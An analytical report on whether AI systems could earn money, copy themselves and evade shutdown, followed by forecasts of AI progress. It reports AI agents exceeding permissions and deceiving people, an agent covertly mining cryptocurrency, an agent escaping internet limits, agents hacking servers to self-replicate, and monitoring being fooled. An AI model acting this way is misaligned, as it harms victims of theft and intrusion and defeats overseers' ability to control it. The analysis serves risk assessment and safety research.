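Freelance work needs no premises or stock, so it would suit an AI system better. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI tested AI agents on such work with the Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results.

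The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, reached 3.75%. Many failures were basic, such as unfinished videos and files that would not open. Models from late 2026 are much better at long tasks, so they would probably score higher.

An agent can support itself on such work only if its average income per attempt exceeds the average cost:

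*p* × *w* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a client accepts the work, *w* is the payment for accepted work and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Manus produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects, a success rate of 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or $287 each, so Manus would have earned about $7 per attempt. All 240 projects were worth about $144,000, or $600 each, and the same success rate on projects of average value would have earned $15 per attempt.

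The table is a calculation that assumes each attempt takes an hour and costs $11, the hourly rate of GPT-6.2 Astra in its median run on the Zero Energy network. The payment is fixed at $287.

| Share of work accepted | Income per attempt | Income minus an $11 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Manus) | $7 | –$4 |
| 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5) | $11 | about zero |
| 10% (hypothetical) | $29 | +$18 |

The break-even success rate is misleadingly low, at about 3.8%. A freelancer at that level would disappoint 25 clients for every one it satisfied, and the freelance site would close its account. Agents in the index are also given each project, whereas a freelancer has to compete for work. An honest agent would therefore need a success rate far above break-even to keep clients and a good reputation. Reaching that rate is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of running the model.

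### Theft, diverted computers and persuasion

A thief can fail nearly every time and keep trying, because a thief has no reputation to protect. The clearest evidence of this comes from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a shared public ledger. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed. They ran all their tests on simulated copies of the ledgers, so nobody lost money.

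Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts, or 51%. Because the models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, the researchers looked separately at contracts that real attackers robbed after that data ended. On those, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took a simulated $4.6 million. The researchers also reported that the simulated amount stolen from recent contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. That rate is a poor measure of skill, because the amount depends heavily on how much money a few vulnerable contracts held.

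Another test from the same project bears more directly on whether an AI system could support itself. GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws and found two from which it could steal a total of $3,694. The search cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract. In the formula, *p* was 0.07% and *w* was $1,847, so the average income was about $1.30 per attempt.

So an agent from 2025 could just about have covered its running costs by theft, even though very few of its attempts succeeded. The profit was only $218, and two successes are too few to show that the method would pay reliably. The income would also be hard to increase, because each flaw pays only once and other thieves and the contracts' owners are looking for the same flaws. But cheaper or more capable models would increase the profit.

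An AI system might also take computing power without buying it. A team at Alibaba described such a case in its technical report on ROME, a coding agent it was training with reinforcement learning. A firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to the agent. Without being told to do either, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the processors to mining cryptocurrency, which means performing calculations in return for newly issued coins.

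This is the closest thing to a real case of an AI system acquiring resources unasked. The evidence is a single report from the developer, who said little about how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins. Trial-and-error training produces a lot of odd behavior, so the episode doesn't show that the agent had a plan for the money. Mining on such processors usually earns less than it costs to rent them, so it makes sense only for someone who isn't paying for them.

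Persuasion is another possible source of income. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which makes this much stronger evidence than a survey of opinions. But people in an experiment have agreed to listen to the appeal, and most people ignore unsolicited requests for money. A fraudster who can contact millions of people at almost no cost could still profit from the few who reply.

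### From separate skills to a working copy

After the 2023 tests, AISI built RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks that cover the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks use. In 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded on more than half of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

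The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and were weaker at installing themselves on new computers and keeping access to those computers.

AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real system would have to complete several in a row without being detected. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4).

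*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, combined the stages in one test. The researchers told each agent to break into a practice server, copy a complete AI model and harness onto it, and start the copy running. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The percentages exclude attempts in which the model refused the task.

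| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models also improved, from a 0% success rate with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. All three Claude models could break into the server nearly every time, so their gains came from transferring the files and getting the copy to run. This is one of the later stages at which AISI found models weak in 2025, and models improved greatly at it within nine months.

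The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers, out of the agents' reach. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one run, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt, and it spread through three more machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. At the 33% rate in the table, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so this one chain shows that such spread is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work.

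The servers were also very easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and a stored password that gave access to the whole machine. Air and colleagues told the agents where to find the target and made sure it had the powerful processors a copy would need. Outside the test, an agent would have to find such machines itself. Air and colleagues did not test this step, but they think it is probably the main obstacle to AI systems spreading on the internet.

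### Staying hidden and staying on

In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could create a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to non-public information about how the companies used these models.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR found the agents much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at work whose results are easy to check. This agrees with Irregular's later finding that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding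 detection.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. But current models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, and monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. This protection will last only as long as models have to write down their plans and do so honestly.

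METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which suggests that even a large unauthorised effort can go unnoticed for a while.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. AISI had likewise seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself in its tests. But even without such motives in the model, a criminal or a government could deliberately launch a self-supporting AI system, as Air and colleagues point out, using an open-weight model that would not need to escape.

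### What stands in the way

**Identity checks** protect bank accounts, cryptocurrency exchanges and many cloud services. Whether an AI system can pass them depends partly on its ability, because a better model can produce more convincing documents, and partly on how carefully the provider examines those documents. A human accomplice can get round the checks by opening the account for the system. Andon Labs openly acted for Luna in a similar way when it signed the lease.

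**Payment controls** depend much less on how capable the AI system is. The AI shopkeeper in Project Vend could not have spent money without approval, however good the model was, because Anthropic gave it no way to pay. Such controls work only while an agent depends on accounts that somebody else owns, and an agent can hold its own money in cryptocurrency without a bank's approval.

Account closures depend almost entirely on people and the monitoring software they run. A cloud company closes an account when bills go unpaid or when it notices abuse. A rogue AI system that paid on time and did ordinary freelance work might look like any other customer. It could be harder to find than one that stole, because theft prompts complaints that give investigators leads.

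**Hardware** is a physical limit that is hard to remove quickly. Qwen3.5-122B has about 119 gigabytes of weights and needs two high-end processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older processor, at $1 to $2 an hour. That is $24 to $48 a day, about what Claude Opus 5 had left per day from its simulated vending business. A small model would probably earn less than Opus 5 did, so even the cheapest of these systems would struggle to cover the cost of its processor by running such a business.

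The hardware limit also affects how dangerous a self-supporting system would be. The most capable models probably need far more hardware, and an outsider would first have to steal their weights. The first AI systems to support themselves would therefore probably run on smaller open-weight models, while the people hunting them could use more capable models. This advantage will shrink if small models keep improving.

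Growth adds a further requirement, which resembles the condition for an epidemic. If each copy tries *n* suitable targets before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it leaves on average

*R* = *n* × *s*

new copies. The population grows only if *R* is greater than 1. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, each copy would need just over three suitable targets. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted that long would have time for at least 240 attempts.

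The limiting factors in this calculation are therefore the values of *n* and *s* on the real internet, not time, and nobody has measured either value. Few servers have suitable processors, and most of those that do are better protected than the ones in the test. Their owners would probably notice a hidden AI model in less than ten days, because it would take up expensive capacity that somebody else wanted to use. Once investigators recognised one copy, they could search for others like it, and *n* would fall. A system that rented its computers would face a similar condition, since its surplus income would determine how many copies it could add.

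### Thinner evidence than for hacking or science

The evidence on hacking includes confirmed flaws in widely used software and real victims of AI-assisted attacks, and anyone with the right software can check the mathematical proofs. By contrast, the evidence on self-supporting AI consists mostly of simulations, tests of separate skills, shops that people helped to run, and one developer's account of a training incident. No published test covers the whole cycle, in which a system earns money, pays for its own computers, survives attempts to remove it and expands.

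Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the quality of 19 studies. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the only two studies they had on it found opposing results. They stress that the grades describe the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the jump to 81% in Palisade's test. That test would not resolve their main criticism, that none of the studies resembles real conditions closely enough.

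Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to supply such evidence for the most dangerous abilities. Researchers could still test much more than they have, for example by giving an agent a small budget and real clients, with a person watching and a reliable way to switch it off.

AI companies now have less formal reason to test for autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release. Both companies made these changes while success rates in the available tests were rising.

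## Whether progress is slowing, and how forecasts have fared

The three claims are mostly about AI systems better than the ones tested so far, so they depend on progress continuing. Up to late 2026, neither the time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) showed a slowdown. That is weak evidence about 2027, because growth looks almost the same whether or not it is about to level off.

### Why a slowdown is hard to see coming

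The logistic equation is the usual description of growth that levels off:

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the present level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times today's level, *N*/*K* is 0.1 and growth still runs at 90% of its original rate. Suppose the quantity originally doubled every four months:

| Period | Growth with no ceiling | Growth with a ceiling at ten times today's level |
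|---|---|---|
| Past year | 8 times | 7.3 times |
| Next year | 8 times | 4.7 times |
| Year after that | 8 times | 1.9 times |

A forecaster would have to distinguish 7.3-fold growth from 8-fold growth to see this slowdown coming, and METR's data are too imprecise for that. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 14.5 hours before the March correction, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

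An acceleration would be just as hard to spot early as a slowdown, so the arguments about 2027 are mostly about causes, such as whether companies are running out of something they need.

### The rising price of each gain

Reinforcement learning drove much of the acceleration after 2024, and there is good reason to expect its contribution to shrink. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 by reassigning computers. Once the share is 50%, reassigning the rest can only double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer adds computing power. For similar reasons, *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that the doubling time would return to 7 months from about 3.5 in 2026 or 2027.

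There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026. The ECI had kept rising at about the same rate, and METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The commentary's guess was that AI would double the speed of companies' research in about early 2028 if the fast trend held. METR's estimate was close to that level more than a year earlier.

One reader of the commentary noticed a possible sign of slowing. Horizons at 80% success seemed to rise quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then return to their earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3 model. This is hard to interpret because METR warns that its curve fits the 80% horizon poorly. A slowdown also would not undo earlier gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every 7 months, which puts AI two years ahead of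 the old trend.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument about cost. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he concluded from OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models that ten times as much reinforcement learning improved results about as much as letting the model reason three times as long. At that rate, matching the benefit of 100 times as much reasoning would take 10,000 times as much training. Longer reasoning, by contrast, adds to the cost of every use of the model. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

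*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025), a study of the cost of running benchmarks, found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models, which supports Ord. But it also found that the price of reaching any fixed score fell about five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. More recently, the median cost of a successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later.

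These falling prices are good evidence against the view that new abilities will stay too expensive to use, but they only partly rebut Ord's argument. If each gain needs ten times the resources of the last, companies can keep up the pace as long as larger budgets and better efficiency together supply that tenfold increase on time. By Ord's argument, progress will slow when either budget growth or efficiency gains falter, and budgets are easier to check.

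### Chips, electricity and money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. Tom's Hardware reported that this was 77% more than in 2025. Four more years of 77% growth would bring spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, or roughly 6% of today's world economy. Investors might pay that if AI earned enough, but growth at this rate seems unlikely to continue much longer. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that the expansion will slow after 2030, when further growth would cost trillions of dollars.

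Electricity and memory chips could become limits sooner, because power stations and chip factories take years to build even when money is plentiful. Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, close to the output of a nuclear reactor. Four doublings would take a single site to about 15 gigawatts. A company can ease this problem by spreading its computers over several sites, and a memory shortage would raise prices before it stopped anyone from building.

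How much a shortage of computing power (compute) would slow progress depends on how well AI labour can substitute for compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour doubled the pace at Anthropic without compute limiting it, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. He still finds it plausible that compute will limit progress later. Some new methods may also work only at larger scale, so researchers could not discover them without bigger training runs.

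Davidson's first point assumes that Anthropic did not also give its researchers much more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli thinks it did. If so, the doubled pace is weaker evidence of how research would go with a fixed supply of chips, and the stronger bottleneck views could still be right.

### Objections to the method itself

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that all *n* tokens are correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

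The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but agents plainly can. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used tens of millions of tokens per run on AISI's hardest range and succeeded every time, which would be impossible if a single mistake made a run fail.

LeCun's broader objection, that text teaches a model too little about how the physical world behaves, has held up better. The slow growth of time horizons in self-driving is consistent with it, as are the modest results when novices used AI in a biology laboratory. But an attack on a computer network or a proof in Lean requires no knowledge of the physical world. So LeCun could be right about human-level intelligence even if AI systems become extremely good at hacking and mathematics.

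Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues that the models do badly on problems unlike those in their training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against a simple version of that view, although a mathematician chose the approach. OpenAI's data on its own agents fit his view better, because the agents still fail at many jobs that are routine for the people who assign them.

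### The slowdowns of 2024 and 2025

People have announced the end of rapid progress before. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported that larger models were bringing diminishing returns. OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, had reportedly improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

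The reports of a slowdown were probably right about pre-training, but they were a poor guide to the following year. OpenAI had already shown an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, and reinforcement learning soon produced the gains that bigger pre-training runs had not. Epoch AI later estimated that progress had sped up from about April 2024, so it was already faster when the reports spread.

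The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released several better models since GPT-4, so GPT-5 looked like a small step from the most recent one. But time horizons had grown from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in 29 months, doubling about every five months.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. Instead, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. By this measure, progress was about 50% faster than in the past but fell short of the most ambitious expectations.

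Models reached an 8-hour horizon about six months later than forecast. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of about 6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a wide margin of error.

In both episodes, observers judged the whole field by one method or one product. That is a reason to distrust the next claim that progress has stalled, but it doesn't guarantee that progress will recover again. In 2024 a replacement for larger pre-training runs was nearly ready, but it is not clear what would replace reinforcement learning if its gains ran out.

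### Slowing by choice

Progress can also slow because companies pause their work. OpenAI paused product-related reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

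On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

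None of this delayed OpenAI for long. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, 11 weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The ECI has recently risen about 16 points a year, so a two-week stop means about 0.6 points less progress, which is far too little to see on a chart.

Calls for a longer slowdown have divided the industry. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of development, first within the industry and then between countries. The Indian Express reports that several rival companies backed the slowdown, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. ETV Bharat reports that when Amodei made his appeal, Anthropic's own progress had doubled in speed and METR was inside the company measuring it.

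To coordinate the pace, companies would also need to agree on how to measure it. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since set out a five-part plan for legislation, and that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. This measure avoids the faulty questions found in many benchmarks. But base models have only been through pre-training, so their perplexity would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

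If public benchmark scores level off in 2027, outsiders may not be able to tell whether companies have failed to build better models or are keeping them private. Forecasters mostly avoid this problem by predicting what would happen without a deliberate slowdown.

### How forecasters turn trends into dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It defines a Superhuman AI Researcher by the same standard, applied to the company's researchers. Forecasters can use a trend to predict when either will arrive only if they also decide what level on the trend corresponds to that milestone.

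The project originally used METR's time horizon, which caused two problems. Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the forecast depends heavily on whether successive doublings get easier or harder. If the milestone is a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, reaching it from 16 hours takes just over ten doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and the rest take equally long, the milestone is 41 months away. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it is 26 months away, and if each takes 10% longer, 67 months.

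According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one assumption in the project's full model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33, so it is easier to check, but nobody knows whether its date is more accurate.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives in August. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity must then grow from 1 to 19:

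log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counted from August 2026, that puts the date at May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the quantity would start at 0.2 and the date would be about a year later.

The estimated doubling time depends mostly on a judgement about how far to trust surveys of Anthropic's staff. The staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, an uplift of 4, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

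The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. All three set the same input to one larger model, however, so they share its other assumptions. The forecasters still disagreed with one another in August about when an Automated Coder would arrive:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
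| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The move to 2027

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

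They tried several ways of estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Their model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its work is automated | late 2027 |
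| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data about one company. The February date is the least reliable, because when forecasters keep only the rare simulations that match a surprising result, they select those in which many things happened quickly, and these also reach the next milestone early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why.

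The forecast also depends on which of METR's estimates is right. METR's analysis of all developers' models found a speed-up by a factor of 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3, at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. There would then be little reason to move the date by years.

Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. His position seems better supported, given how much rests on partly redacted evidence from one company.

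Jack Clark of Anthropic has also revised his forecast. In May, he put the chance of an AI system training its own successor without human help at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). He now thinks 2027 is the more likely year. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he was partly persuaded by TasteVal, a benchmark on which AI's skill at designing and interpreting experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best model beat human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost, but the benchmark has only eight tasks and does not test whether a model can choose a good problem.

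Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months AI could kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters, most of whom expect the greatest risks in a few years. It also describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small circle. Many of them changed their minds after reading the same report, so their agreement should be treated as closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

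### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

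The institute's demanding definition requires an AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one field. But the difference in definitions can't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures forecasters give at least a 35% chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028, which would come close to meeting the institute's standard.

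Forecasters on the website Metaculus are in between. In July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The second milestone requires a robot to assemble a model car, which helps explain the four-year difference. The panel's and Metaculus's forecasts both predate METR's report and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they may have changed since.

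### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August they put it at 70% to 90%. In November they calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. These estimates cover different sets of predictions, so they don't show that overall progress overtook the scenario in the autumn.

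Kokotajlo's own dates have moved a good deal. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, his median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, and his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. That median moved to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. A forecast that moves two years in about eight months is probably uncertain by at least two years in each direction.

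Critics also drew firm conclusions from the delay. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast for an AI system that could take over AI research back to 2027. Marcus may still be right about AGI, but he treated a revised forecast as if it had settled the question.

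Forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have mostly been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that its median expert is probably still underestimating progress substantially. AISI also underestimated progress in its failed prediction about Zero Energy.

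Predictions about AI replacing people or transforming work have more often been too early. In January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help with most research tasks of even two to four hours. Anthropic had also predicted that AI would match Amodei's description of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely, and little time remains for it to happen.

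A year and a half of rapid progress on benchmarks hardly shortened the forecast wait for the first general AI system on Metaculus. At the end of 2024, the median forecast was 2031, about six and a half years away, according to the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. By July 2026, the median was October 2032, a little over six years away.

The errors suggest that forecasters should move their predictions of test results earlier and their predictions of large practical changes somewhat later. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the recent acceleration was mainly in easily checked work, and Naam's claim that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its benchmark scores. If this pattern holds, AI systems may pass the next cyber range early but take longer than enthusiasts expect to transform medicine or run a business without people.

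METR's finding at Anthropic only partly fits the pattern. The effect was on real research and came sooner than most forecasters expected, but METR measured it largely with benchmarks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder test, because the company would have to be willing to lose every human researcher. Forecasts of when AI will replace people have usually been too early, which is another reason to put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.
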